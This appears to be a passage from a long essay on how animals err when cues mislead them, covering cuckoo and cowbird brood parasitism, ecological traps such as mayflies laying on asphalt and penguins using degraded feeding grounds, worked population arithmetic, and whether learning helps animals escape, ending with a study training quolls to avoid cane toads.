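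A simplified version with numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that a brood is worth 4, that cuckoos take a share $p$ of nests, and that getting rid of a cuckoo chick early is worth $s$, because the parents can try again. In any later nest, a bird that accepts every chick expects $4(1-p)$. A bird that learned from its first brood does better only if

$$(1-p)\big[4(1-p)+ps\big] > 4(1-p),$$

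because with probability $p$ it learned the wrong chick and gets nothing. This simplifies to $s > 4$. Learning pays only if the chance to start again is worth more than a full brood, and it can hardly be, since the new nest comes later in the season and may get a cuckoo too. The parasitism rate drops out altogether.

Lotem's argument against learning to recognise chicks does not apply where the parasite's chick grows up with the host's. A bird parasitised in its first nest then learns to accept both kinds of chick, which leaves it no worse off than if it had learned nothing. The model therefore also explains why chick recognition is found mostly in hosts that raise parasites alongside their own young. In Africa, young *Vidua* finches grow up in mixed broods and have evolved mouth markings like those of their hosts' nestlings.

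Some hosts do desert parasitic chicks that leave them with no young of their own. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, studied superb fairy-wrens in Australia, the usual host of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. According to a University of Cambridge research page, fairy-wrens reject the cuckoo chick at 40% of nests. The female stops feeding it and starts building a new nest, and the chick starves. She responds to the chick being alone, when fairy-wrens usually raise three or four, and to a call that sounds wrong. Females get better at rejecting cuckoo chicks with experience of raising their own young.

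This doesn't refute Lotem's argument, because a rule such as "be suspicious of a lone chick" doesn't require a bird to have learned what its own chicks look like. Fairy-wrens may also gain more from starting again. Breeding seasons in Australia can last five months, and Davies notes that this leaves plenty of time for another nest. In *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003) made a similar point about recognition in reed warblers, which deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks in their study. A parent that gave up after an unusually long spell of feeding, for example, would desert some cuckoos without recognising any.

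Defence against parasitic eggs also weakens selection for defence against parasitic chicks. If cuckoos lay in 6% of nests and warblers reject a fifth of the cuckoo eggs, fewer than 5% of pairs will have a cuckoo chick to recognise.

### Lag, equilibrium and retaliation

Acceptance is more puzzling when the parasite's egg looks nothing like the host's, because rejecting it should be easy. In 1789, the English naturalist Gilbert White wondered why dunnocks, which lay plain blue eggs, put up with the cuckoo's spotted brown ones. In North America, Rothstein put real or artificial cowbird eggs into the nests of many species. In six species, an average of 96% of birds rejected the egg, while in twelve others an average of only 13.5% did. No species fell between 43% and 87%. American robins reject about 100% of natural cowbird eggs, according to *Which egg features predict egg rejection responses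 in American robins?*.

Rothstein proposed that some species accept parasitic eggs because of evolutionary lag. They would do better to reject them, but the defence hasn't spread yet, either because no bird in the population has it or because selection hasn't had time. The rival explanation is equilibrium, in which acceptance persists because rejecting would leave hosts with fewer young on average, as it would for warblers below the 19% threshold.

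A rough calculation shows how long lag could last. Suppose that cuckoos parasitise 5% of nests and that, as with the poor copy above, $q$ is 0.95 and $e$ is 0.05. A rejecting bird then raises about 2.5% more young than an accepting one. If rejection is inherited in the simplest way and begins in one bird in ten thousand, it takes about 370 generations to reach half the population. Now suppose that cowbirds parasitise half of all nests and that each cowbird halves the host's brood. A bird that always rejects correctly then raises a third more young, and rejection reaches half the population in about 32 generations. This fits Davies's report that only 5 of 51 cowbird hosts reject at intermediate rates, compared with 17 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Heavier parasitism may move a species through the intermediate stage faster.

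The best evidence for lag comes from cowbirds, which spread across North America over the last two centuries as people cleared forests. Davies describes a comparison by Hosoi and Rothstein between grassland and scrub birds, which have long lived with cowbirds, and forest birds, which met them recently. The old hosts reject more, and among them, species that lose more to a cowbird chick are more likely to reject. There is no such relation among the new hosts.

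Some evidence also supports the equilibrium explanation. Small-billed birds may be unable to grip a thick-shelled cowbird egg, in which case they can only desert the nest or accept the egg. When some species in an area evolve rejection, the parasite's numbers fall, and parasitism of the other species may then become too rare for rejection to benefit them. Davies concludes that both kinds of case probably occur in nature.

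Parasites may also punish hosts for rejecting their eggs. *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) tested this with prothonotary warblers in Illinois, which nest in holes and accept cowbird eggs. The researchers put nest boxes on greased poles that other predators couldn't climb. When they removed the cowbird's egg and cowbirds could still get in, 56% of 46 nests lost most or all of their eggs. When they left the egg in place, 6% of 32 nests did. When they removed the egg and then shut cowbirds out, none of 16 nests did. Among nests that cowbirds had not parasitised, 20% of 72 lost most or all of their eggs, which suggests that cowbirds also destroy nests to make the hosts lay again. Cowbirds parasitised 85% of the replacement nests, compared with 36% of other nests at the same time of year.

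A host that ejects the cowbird egg keeps its nest 44% of the time, and a host that accepts it keeps its nest 94% of the time. Leaving aside second nests, a host therefore raises more young on average by accepting if it can raise at least 47% of a normal brood beside the cowbird. Prothonotary warblers probably meet this condition, since nests where the researchers removed the egg produced 60% fewer young than nests where they left it.

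*Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) found no sign of cowbird retaliation in old records of dark-eyed junco nests in Virginia, some of which had lost cowbird eggs to researchers. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the egg fledged any juncos, and the 116 nests that lost it did better. The nests weren't assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Cowbirds also reached the site only in the 1960s, and Turner and colleagues think retaliation may be a habit of particular places or individuals. Retaliation could do little to make hosts accept common cuckoos, because a pair that accepts a cuckoo raises none of its own young anyway.

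Retaliation can benefit the parasite even though its egg is already gone. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* models how retaliation can spread once hosts adjust their behaviour. If a punished host accepts the next egg, the parasite's later young benefit. Even if hosts don't adjust, a cowbird that destroys a nest gains another chance to lay.

### How much hosts lose

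The share of nests parasitised varies so much that no single figure describes how much hosts lose by raising other birds' young. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* and *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* report the highest rates cited here, for a favourite cuckoo host in China.

| Host and parasite | Place | Nests parasitised | Source |
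|---|---|---|---|
| Reed warbler, common cuckoo | Britain | 6% | Davies |
| Reed warbler, common cuckoo | Wicken Fen, 1985 | 22% | Davies |
| Oriental reed warbler, common cuckoo | Two populations in China | 14.8% and 34.3% | *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities* |
| Oriental reed warbler, common cuckoo | Northern China | 34.3% to 65.5% | *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* |
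| Barn swallow, common cuckoo | Liao River estuary, China | 0 of 349 nests | Tian and colleagues |
| Magpie, great spotted cuckoo | Spain, over nine years | 40%, rising to 60% | Davies |
| Prothonotary warbler, brown-headed cowbird | Illinois, 1996–2002 | About half | Hoover and Robinson |
| Dark-eyed junco, brown-headed cowbird | Virginia, 1990–2012 | Almost none to over 20%, by year | Turner and colleagues |

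If a cuckoo host accepts every egg, the share of its young that it loses roughly equals the share of its nests that are parasitized, so a population with 65% parasitism would lose about two-thirds of its young. Oriental reed warblers lose less than that because they reject nearly all eggs that look different from their own and some that look similar. British reed warblers lose around 5% of their young on average, but the loss falls entirely on a few pairs.

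These losses don't translate directly into fewer birds. At Wicken Fen, cuckoos declined steeply while the number of warblers stayed stable, according to the University of Cambridge. Perhaps the extra young raised as parasitism fell found no room to breed. In Virginia, Turner and colleagues found no relation between how many junco nests cowbirds parasitised in a given year and how many nests succeeded, although the parasitised nests did badly.

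A parasitic bird is a greater risk to a host population when it can also use other hosts. A cuckoo that specialises in one species has fewer nests to lay in as that species declines. Brown-headed cowbirds use more than 100 species, so they can stay common while one of them becomes rare. Peer and colleagues (2018) say that cowbirds have worsened the effects of habitat loss on endangered North American hosts. In these cases parasitism adds to a decline that has other causes, and it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to hosts accepting cowbirds.

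### The optimizer outside the nest

A warbler that feeds a cuckoo does little optimizing. It compares no outcomes, and it works about as hard as it would for its own brood. The pair still loses all the eggs and chicks it had in the nest, contrary to the argument that divergence stays small without planning. The strong optimization is in the cuckoo's lineage, where selection has kept the eggs, calls and habits that got past the hosts' defenses. The cuckoos need no foresight either, since the chick that pushes the hosts' eggs and chicks out of the nest is blind and a few hours old.

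Much of the cuckoo's behaviour matches the weak points in its hosts' defences. Davies's model-egg experiments showed that warblers reject any egg that appears before they have begun their clutch, are more likely to reject one that appears at dawn, when they themselves lay, and become more suspicious when they see a cuckoo. Cuckoos lay very quickly, in the afternoon, during the host's laying period. Females also often give a loud chuckle after laying. York and Davies, in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy*, found that this call resembles a hawk's and makes parasitism more likely to succeed, because it directs the hosts' attention to their own safety.

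Cuckoo eggs are the clearest sign that selection on cuckoos responds to what hosts can detect. Europe has at least fifteen types of cuckoo egg, and each female tends to favour one host. Cuckoo eggs match the host's eggs well where hosts reject odd ones. Cuckoos that use dunnocks, which do not reject odd eggs, have never evolved a blue egg like the dunnock's. Competition between cuckoos could also favour mimicry, since a second cuckoo might remove the first one's egg if it stood out. This pressure is much weaker than rejection by reed warblers, because only 14% of their parasitised nests got a second visit.

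The same thing happens with chicks where hosts reject chicks. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) presents evidence that bronze-cuckoo chicks came to resemble fairy-wren chicks because the wrens deserted those that didn't. Individual chicks can also adjust their calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched bronze-cuckoos from fairy-wren nests to those of buff-rumped thornbills. The chicks at first called like fairy-wrens, and their calls changed over the nestling period until they closely matched the thornbills'. But not all cuckoos match every host. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that fledgling Levaillant's cuckoos sound like the young of their main host, the brown babbler,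 but those raised by a secondary host mostly don't sound like its young. Either the chicks can't make the calls or the secondary host doesn't treat them worse for sounding different.

An animal with fixed responses can't invent new mistakes, which was part of the case for expecting its errors to be mild. But fixed responses also make it easier for an evolving parasite to exploit the animal. When a host responds the same way for thousands of years, each improvement in the parasite's signal keeps working, so selection can build on it.

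All this is consistent with the view that hard optimization causes the harm, since the cuckoo's lineage is a powerful optimizer and its success hurts the warbler. But that view then supports no conclusion about animals that plan little, because how much such an animal loses depends on what is optimizing against it as well as on how it makes its own choices.

Hosts evolve too, which limits their losses. African cuckoos lay almost perfect copies of the eggs of drongos, the songbirds that raise their young. But each female drongo's eggs have their own colour and markings, so a cuckoo that picks a nest at random seldom matches the eggs in it. In a simulation in *When perfection isn't enough*, drongos rejected 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs. When all the simulated drongos laid identical eggs, they rejected 35.9%.

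## How much animals lose in ecological traps

A cuckoo's eggs and calls evolved to get past its hosts' defences, but animals also make errors over things that didn't evolve to exploit them, as when mayflies lay their eggs on roads. Biologists call such errors evolutionary traps. The kind they study most is the ecological trap, in which an animal chooses a bad place to live or breed.

### What makes something a trap

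Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, distinguish two degrees of trap. In a severe trap, animals prefer the worse habitat, while in an equal-preference trap they can't tell it from a better one and settle in both equally. Both kinds require that a better habitat be available. Robertson and Blumstein, in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, don't count animals as trapped if they settle in a poor place because they have nowhere else to go.

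Animals can also make the opposite error and avoid good habitat because it looks bad. For example, lamps on a beach keep female sea turtles away from suitable places to lay eggs. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* counts this underuse among the errors that cause traps.

*Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) distinguishes ecological traps from mimicry, such as a cuckoo's egg. It treats mimicry as a form of communication in which one animal sends another false information, though not necessarily consciously. A trap has no sender. For example, nest predators benefit when the edge of a wood attracts songbirds, but they did not evolve to make the edge attractive.

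The distinction is less clear when people set the trap deliberately. In a campaign to clear more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands, hunters on the ground and in the air first removed about 99% of them. The last goats were hard to find, so managers released captured females wearing radio collars. Goats seek company, and hunters tracked each female to the group she joined. Managers also sterilised some females and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, which attracted males that had been avoiding people. The managers improved their lure much as selection improves a cuckoo's call, whereas nobody is trying to make asphalt more attractive to mayflies.

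An accidental trap forms when a habitat's attractiveness no longer matches its quality, which can happen in three ways:

- The cues improve while quality stays the same. Asphalt was never any use to a mayfly, but it can look more like water than a stream does.
- Quality falls while the cues stay the same. In the Negev Desert, a planting project put trees where none had grown before. Predatory birds used them as perches for hunting an endangered lizard, whose own cues for choosing habitat had nothing to do with trees.
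- The cues improve and quality falls at the same time. Logging can create an abrupt edge between forest and field that attracts both songbirds and the mammals that raid their nests.

An ecological trap is more severe when the poor habitat's cues are stronger. Robertson and Hutto imagine a bird that judges habitat by how densely shrubs grow. If a restoration project plants shrubs on a poor site at their usual density, the bird will settle there as readily as on a good site, which is an equal-preference trap. If the project plants them more densely than they grow naturally, the bird will prefer the poor site, which is a severe trap.

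### The evidence a trap requires

Robertson and Hutto call a habitat an ecological trap only if animals like it at least as much as another habitat but do worse in it, by some reasonable measure of fitness such as survival or the number of young.

Population density can be a misleading measure of which habitat animals prefer, though researchers often use it, for example by counting nests. A crowded habitat may be full of animals that stronger rivals have driven out of a better one. Dominant animals may also hold large territories in the habitat they like best, so that habitat can have the lowest density.

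Robertson and Hutto recommend better signs of preference. If animals prefer a habitat, migrants should settle there first, dominant animals should hold it, and those that breed there should return. Their numbers there should also change less from year to year, because other habitats fill up only when animals are plentiful. The most direct method is to give animals a choice in an experiment.

*Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes* applies this reasoning to thick-billed longspurs, a grassland bird, in Montana. Crop fields are a trap if the longspurs settle there first and breed badly. If they move into the fields only once the native prairie is full, birds that breed badly there have not necessarily made a mistake.

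One bad season doesn't prove that a habitat is an ecological trap. Robertson and Hutto note that the best nest site varies from year to year, so a preference that lowers breeding success in a short study may still increase it over a lifetime. Accepting cuckoo eggs likewise benefits reed warblers over a lifetime where cuckoos are scarce.

### Four cases

Field experiments by Kriska and colleagues (1998), described by Robertson and Hutto, showed that mayflies prefer some roads to water because the polarized light that guides them is more uniform over asphalt than over a pond or stream. A female that lays on asphalt loses her whole clutch. These experiments are among the strongest evidence for any ecological trap because the researchers gave the insects a choice and assigned the treatments at random.

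Lit bridges mislead mayflies with two cues. Egri, Száz and colleagues (2017), in *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges*, studied *Ephoron virgo*, whose females fly upstream after dark before laying. A bridge's reflection interrupts the polarized light they follow along the river, and they gather in front of the bridge. Any nearby street lamps draw them away from the river, and many end up on the asphalt, where they lay their eggs and die.

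Egri and colleagues tested a remedy on two tributaries of the Danube in August 2016. They hung two bright LED floodlights from a bridge, three metres below the road, and photographed the two nearest street lamps about three times a minute. The swarm lasted about an hour, during which they switched the floodlights off three times for three to six minutes. Mayflies appeared at the street lamps in large numbers only after the floodlights went off. The third switch-off had little effect because the swarming was nearly over.

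The photographs showed 32,498 mayflies at one river and 47,072 at the other. These totals aren't death counts, because the same insect could appear in many photographs, but a single photograph showed 1,620. Egri and colleagues didn't count lost eggs, but they report that mayflies that reached the street lamps inevitably died on the road or in the ditch below. The same attraction to light kept the insects over the water when the light hung there and killed them when it stood beside the road. The effect on the eggs is the same whether mayflies seek the lamp or, like many moths, get caught beside it.

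**Indigo buntings.** These North American songbirds nest in young growth near the edges of woods. In the past, storms and other disturbances created this habitat, which had relatively few predators. Weldon and Haddad (2005), in *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings*, compared experimentally cut patches with different amounts of edge. Older territorial males were more common in patches with more edge, and males there were more likely to return the next year. Yet birds in those patches, and birds that nested closer to an edge, had lower reproductive success over the year. Robertson and Hutto call this strong evidence of a severe trap. The likely cause is that nest predators also gather at edges.

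This study measures fitness more directly than most because it follows reproduction over a whole season, not just the fate of single nests. Buntings in edge-heavy patches did worse, but not all of them failed.

Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017), in *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, tracked young African penguins from eight sites as they left for the sea. The sample was 54 fledglings, 14 of them rescued chicks reared by hand (African Conservation Foundation, *Endangered African penguins stuck in ecological trap due to overfishing*, 2017). Many headed for cold water rich in chlorophyll, which used to indicate plenty of sardines and anchovies. Overfishing and climate change have since made those fish scarce, and juvenile survival was low in the populations that used the degraded areas.

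Sherley and colleagues used a population model to estimate that penguin breeding numbers are about 50% lower than they would be if the young fed in undamaged waters. Robertson and Blumstein report that South Africa's penguins have declined by 5.6% a year since 1978. At that rate, a 50% loss takes about twelve years, and the decline has lasted nearly forty. If both figures describe the same colonies, the trap explains only part of the decline. The 50% figure is a projection, and it depends on how well the model estimates survival in waters the penguins didn't use.

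Male giant jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with brown beer bottles. In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported putting four bottles on open ground and seeing six males mount them. Robertson and Blumstein explain that males recognise females by size, colour and texture. The short brown bottles had rows of small bumps near the base, and males pursued them while ignoring fertile females nearby. Robertson and colleagues add that green bottles didn't attract males, so size and texture were not enough without the right colour. The attraction ended after the manufacturer removed the bumps.

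The beetles' attraction to bottles is a clear case of misdirected preference, but the published accounts don't include figures for the matings or offspring the beetles lost. A male that spends a day on a bottle may lose a large share of his chances to breed. The females might lose nothing if enough other males find them.

| Case | Evidence of preference | Evidence of lost fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies on asphalt | Choice experiments outdoors | Eggs on asphalt don't hatch |
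| Mayflies at lit bridges | Swarms moved to street lamps when the floodlights went off | Mayflies at the lamps died; nobody counted the lost eggs |
| Indigo buntings | Older males, and more males returning, in patches with more edge | Fewer young over the year |
| African penguins | Tracks of 54 fledglings | Low juvenile survival; effect on breeding numbers from a model |
| Jewel beetles | Males mounted bottles and ignored females | None |

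### Why a stronger preference costs more

Even without measurements, simple arithmetic shows why the strength of a preference matters. Take an invented animal whose numbers multiply by 1.1 a year in good habitat and by 0.6 in a trap that covers 15% of the land. If a share $u$ of the animals settle in the trap, the whole population multiplies each year by

$$1.1(1-u) + 0.6u = 1.1 - 0.5u.$$

When animals settle at random, 15% of them end up in the trap and the population grows by 2.5% a year. If they use the trap twice as much as expected from its area, the population shrinks by 5% a year. After 20 years with unlimited room, the first population would be 64% larger than at the start and the second 64% smaller.

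Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, provide a formula that links an animal's preference to where it ends up. If $g$ is the chance that it picks the trap when both habitats are equally available, and the trap covers a share $A$ of the land, then

$$u = \frac{Ag}{Ag + (1-A)(1-g)}.$$

With $A$ at 0.15, the invented population does as follows:

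| Chance of picking the trap when both habitats are equally available | Share of animals in the trap | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.03 |
| 59% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 71% | 30% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 61% | 0.79 |

A fairly mild preference for the trap is enough to turn growth into decline. Each animal in the trap has the same 45% disadvantage in every row, so a stronger preference makes the error more common but no worse for each animal. As with the choosy nesting bird, none of this involves planning.

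Crowding can hide the damage a trap does. Suppose an area has 1,000 territories, 150 of them in the trap, and every animal takes a trap territory if one is free. When all 1,000 territories are full, only 15% of the animals are in the trap, and the population more than replaces itself. With 750 animals, 20% are in the trap and the population just holds steady. With 300, half are in the trap and the growth factor is 0.85. Below 750, the population shrinks faster as it gets smaller and heads for extinction, although the land and the animals' behaviour have not changed.

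Fletcher and colleagues also describe this effect, but in their simulations the population's starting size mattered less than anything else they varied. Their birds had weaker preferences than the invented animals, so some settled in good habitat even when the trap had room.

### Extinction and escape

*When good animals love bad habitats*, a 2004 review, reports that early models predicted local extinction under most circumstances if a landscape contained a trap. But many trapped populations persist, and Fletcher and colleagues tried to explain why.

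Researchers simulated migratory birds in a landscape with room for about 1,000. At first the birds preferred high-quality habitat, where their numbers could grow by about 7% a year, to moderate habitat, where they could grow by about 2%. After 20 years, the researchers introduced one of two kinds of trap. In a degradation trap, the birds' favourite habitat became so poor that numbers there shrank. In a novel-habitat trap, land the birds had never used began to look like good habitat but was as poor as the degraded habitat in the other trap. The simulation then ran for another 100 years, with 50 repeats for each combination of settings.

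Extinction was more likely in degradation traps, because degradation removed the best habitat. Novel-habitat traps left that habitat in place, so birds that settled in it could make up for losses elsewhere. The difference in extinction risk shrank but remained when the researchers made the two landscapes equally good on average. Roads near streams are a novel-habitat trap for mayflies, while the penguins' fishing grounds are closer to a degradation trap.

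Populations can also escape, if animals that avoid the trap leave more descendants and their descendants avoid it too. Fletcher and colleagues track this with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

In the invented example, let $z$ be 1 if an animal is in the trap and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be its fitness. The covariance of $w$ and $z$ reflects how much worse trapped animals do. When 30% of the animals are in the trap, the covariance is −0.105 and the average fitness $\bar w$ is 0.95. The last term is the average difference in $z$ between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness.

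If all offspring settle in the same kind of habitat as their parents, the last term is zero. The share in the trap then falls by 0.105/0.95, or about 11 percentage points, in one generation, from 30% to 19%, which is just low enough for the population to grow again. If offspring choose without regard to where their parents settled, the last term cancels the covariance, and the share stays at 30% while the population shrinks. Real animals fall between these two cases. Over many generations in the simulations, moderate errors in passing on preferences helped populations escape better than exact copying did, because the errors produced new preferences for selection to act on.

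Some wild populations have escaped ecological traps. Robertson and colleagues report that red-legged frogs took 70 years to evolve avoidance of the introduced bullfrog, a competitor that harmed their tadpoles. A North American butterfly, *Pieris oleracea*, lays eggs on garlic mustard, an invasive plant that was bad for its caterpillars. Where the plant is more common than the native hosts, the caterpillars have become better at living on it, so laying eggs there is less harmful than it was.

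Other populations die out before they can escape the trap. Robertson and Blumstein attribute the loss of one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard to trees planted in the Negev, where it lives. They also cite a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly whose extinction Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan described in 2018.

The checkerspots became trapped by adapting to ribwort plantain, a European weed that cattle ranching had brought to their meadow in Nevada. Caterpillars survived better on plantain than on the native host, so selection favoured females that laid eggs on it, and eventually the whole population depended on it. When people removed the cattle in 2005, grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth. The population died out, though the native plant still grew in drier spots that the change had not affected.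 Checkerspots that used the native plant later recolonised the meadow.

The checkerspots' preference for plantain raised their fitness while it was evolving, and diverged from fitness only when the grass grew. By then, selection had removed the variation in preference that could have saved them, because selection acts only on present success.

In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) produced a trap in the laboratory through adaptation rather than a change in the surroundings. They selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. At the end, the mites still preferred cucumber to tomato, but it had become the wrong choice.

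People can sometimes end a trap by changing the cue. Solar panels reflect polarized light, as water does, and adding a grid of white lines almost entirely stopped three families of aquatic insects from mistaking them for water. Florida has replaced or shielded many lamps near beaches because young turtles crawl towards bright buildings instead of the sea. Green turtle nest counts have since risen a hundredfold, but other conservation measures contributed, so the increase can't be used to estimate how much the lights had harmed the turtles.

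### How common proven traps are

Robertson and Hutto checked 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap, or that others had cited as showing one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, while 18 relied on density. Five met all three requirements, and three of these had enough replicated study sites to count as strong evidence: the mayflies, the buntings, and dragonflies that prefer pools of oil to water and die in them. Robertson and Hutto concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

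The count has grown since then. Robertson and colleagues searched 594 papers on ecological and evolutionary traps and found that 44 of them, about 7%, clearly demonstrated one. Many of the other papers were never designed as tests, so 7% is not an estimate of how many suspected traps are real. It is also not an estimate of how many species face traps, because researchers study places where they already suspect trouble.

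Reviews of one kind of environmental change come closer to estimating how often traps occur. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed research on how birds respond to non-native plants and found evidence of ecological traps in 39% of the articles that tested for them. The overall rate for non-native plants is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to test for a trap where nests are failing.

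Most documented traps are severe, and some reviewers suspect that this is because severe traps are more likely to be published. An insect that prefers a road to a river is a more striking finding than a bird that can't tell two fields apart. If the reviewers are right, the literature overstates how strongly animals typically prefer bad habitat and how much this typically harms them.

The evidence may also be biased toward threatened species. Robertson and Blumstein found that 53% of species in proven traps are threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of bird species and 41% of amphibian species. Traps could be endangering these species, or biologists could just be spending more time studying rare ones. Robertson and Blumstein leave both possibilities open.

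Other traps probably remain undiscovered. Swearer, Morris and colleagues note in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that marine scientists have paid little attention to ecological traps. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, a recent study of a coral reef fish, found that young fish settle on dead coral, which they otherwise rarely choose, if adults of their species are there. This is plausibly a trap, but confirming it still requires evidence that the young fish do worse on dead coral than on the living coral available to them.

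### How large the losses are

The loss per error is often large. Robertson and colleagues combined 27 of the studies in a meta-analysis and estimated that animals in traps had fitness 1.3 standard deviations lower, on average, than animals outside them, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.7. If fitness were normally distributed in both groups, about 90% of the animals outside would have higher fitness than the average trapped animal. The analysis included only studies that had already shown a trap, so the estimate applies to proven traps and not to changed habitats in general.

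The same analysis is weak evidence that stronger preferences go with larger losses. The average loss was greater in severe traps than in equal-preference traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Robertson and colleagues still conclude that stronger preferences lead to progressively worse outcomes. The worked example gives no reason to expect larger losses per trapped animal, because preference there changes only how many animals enter the trap. Losses were significantly greater where better cues alone had caused the trap, possibly because such traps can involve places that were never habitat, like asphalt, where nothing survives.

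Researchers know much less about how often animals make these errors. The mayfly photographs show thousands of insects at two pairs of street lamps, but not what share of the river's females they were. Egri and colleagues note that long stretches of river have no lamps nearby. *Ecological traps* (2016) reports that most research has examined behaviour in a few neighbouring patches of habitat, too small a scale to show how much of a population is in the trap.

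Evidence of how traps affect populations comes mostly from models. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled networks of connected populations and found that traps did most harm when they were common and highly attractive and greatly reduced the fitness of the animals in them. Field evidence is thinner, but it ranges from the lost lizard population to the mayfly *Ephoron virgo*, whose females die in heaps under bridge lamps every summer. The mayfly disappeared from the Danube for decades and returned in the 1990s, presumably because the water was cleaner, even though the bridges were lit. A population can evidently persist even when each trapped female loses all her offspring.

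These errors can last a long time. The frogs took 70 years to evolve out of one, and mayfly swarms have kept returning to lit bridges for decades. An adult mayfly doesn't live long enough to try again. A bunting can breed again the next spring, but the older males in the study tended to return to the patches with the most edge.

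## Whether learning and larger brains reduce the errors

Red-legged frogs needed 70 years of selection to start avoiding bullfrogs. An animal that learns might correct such a mistake within its lifetime, and one that plans might never make it. If cognition mainly corrects errors, animals that learn and plan better should lose less fitness when cues mislead them. If divergence grows with cognitive power, they should lose more, because they would be better at pursuing a proxy that no longer tracks fitness.

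These predictions are hard to test because almost no one has measured both how well a species plans and how much it loses in traps. Most of the evidence concerns learning rather than planning, and a rat with a strong habit can have learned a great deal without planning. Both predictions could also be right if planners lose less than other animals in ordinary years but far more in rare disasters. Studies of typical survival would detect only the smaller losses in ordinary years.

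### What an animal needs in order to learn its way out

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four steps. An animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and change its behaviour. A trap can block any of these steps. Fathead minnows in murky water, for example, don't see a new predator clearly enough to learn what it looks like.

Animals often can't learn from an error because they get no usable feedback from it. Some errors kill the animal the first time, and some choices, such as where an insect lays its eggs, may come only once in a lifetime. Sometimes the harm happens after the animal has left. For example, a frog that leaves its eggs in a pond never finds out that the pond now dries before the tadpoles can leave it. Harm can also come too quickly, as when a train gives an animal no time to connect the noise with the danger.

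Even an animal that experiences the outcome of a choice may misread it. If an option's results have always varied but been good on average, a run of bad ones looks like bad luck. A songbird that loses a brood at the edge of a wood may misread the loss in this way, since nests also fail in good places.

Animals that wrongly avoid something have a different problem, because they never collect the evidence that would correct them. Whether trying an unfamiliar option is worthwhile depends on how long the animal has left to use what it learns. Suppose that a familiar food is worth 3 a meal, and that an unfamiliar one has a one in four chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise worth nothing. The unfamiliar food is worth 2 on average, so an animal eating its last meal should ignore it. An animal with $N$ meals left that tries it once, and keeps to it only if it is good, gains on average

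$$\tfrac14(8-3)N-\tfrac34(3) = 1.25N-2.25,$$

which is positive from two meals onwards. If a bad sample can be fatal, the calculation changes. For an animal with many meals ahead of it, trying the food stops paying once the chance of dying from it exceeds about 42%. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* accordingly predicts that animals whose surroundings contain many poisonous prey will seldom try a new one, even when it is perfectly edible.

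Learning can also create a trap. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats, where discarded fish is easy to get. The fish is poor food for their chicks, but a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time. Lotem argued that for cuckoo hosts, learning to recognise chicks can be worse than not learning. Learning ability is therefore a poor predictor of which species escape. The review's example of a flexible learner that stays trapped is humans, with their liking for sugar and fat.

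### Teaching quolls to leave toads alone

Northern quolls, small marsupial predators of northern Australia, may not survive long enough to learn to avoid the toxic cane toad. People brought the toad to Queensland in 1935, and it has been spreading west ever since. Quolls attack toads as they would frogs, and one large toad can kill a quoll. Quoll populations have crashed or vanished soon after toads arrived.

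Like many animals, quolls learn to avoid a food that has made them ill. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, used this to train quolls to avoid toads without killing them. They gave each of 31 captive-bred young quolls a dead toad weighing under two grams, too small to be lethal, with a nausea-inducing chemical added. Another 31 quolls got no training. They then put radio collars on all 62 and released them at five sites where toads were already living.

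Trained quolls had higher estimated daily "apparent survival" than untrained quolls of the same sex. This measure counts an animal that leaves the area for good as lost. The last column of the table shows what apparent survival over ten days would be if each daily rate continued.

| Quolls | Daily apparent survival | Share remaining after ten days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained females | 0.94 | 54% |
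| Untrained females | 0.84 | 17% |
| Trained males | 0.88 | 28% |
| Untrained males | 0.58 | 0.4% |

The last column can't measure deaths, because the researchers found only 5 of the 17 untrained males dead. The rates are more useful for comparing the groups. The confirmed toad deaths show the same pattern but are few: the 5 untrained males, 2 trained males and no females. If training had made no difference to males, a gap that large would still occur by chance about four times in ten. The chemical also kills parasitic worms, so it might have helped the trained quolls in another way, though probably not within days.

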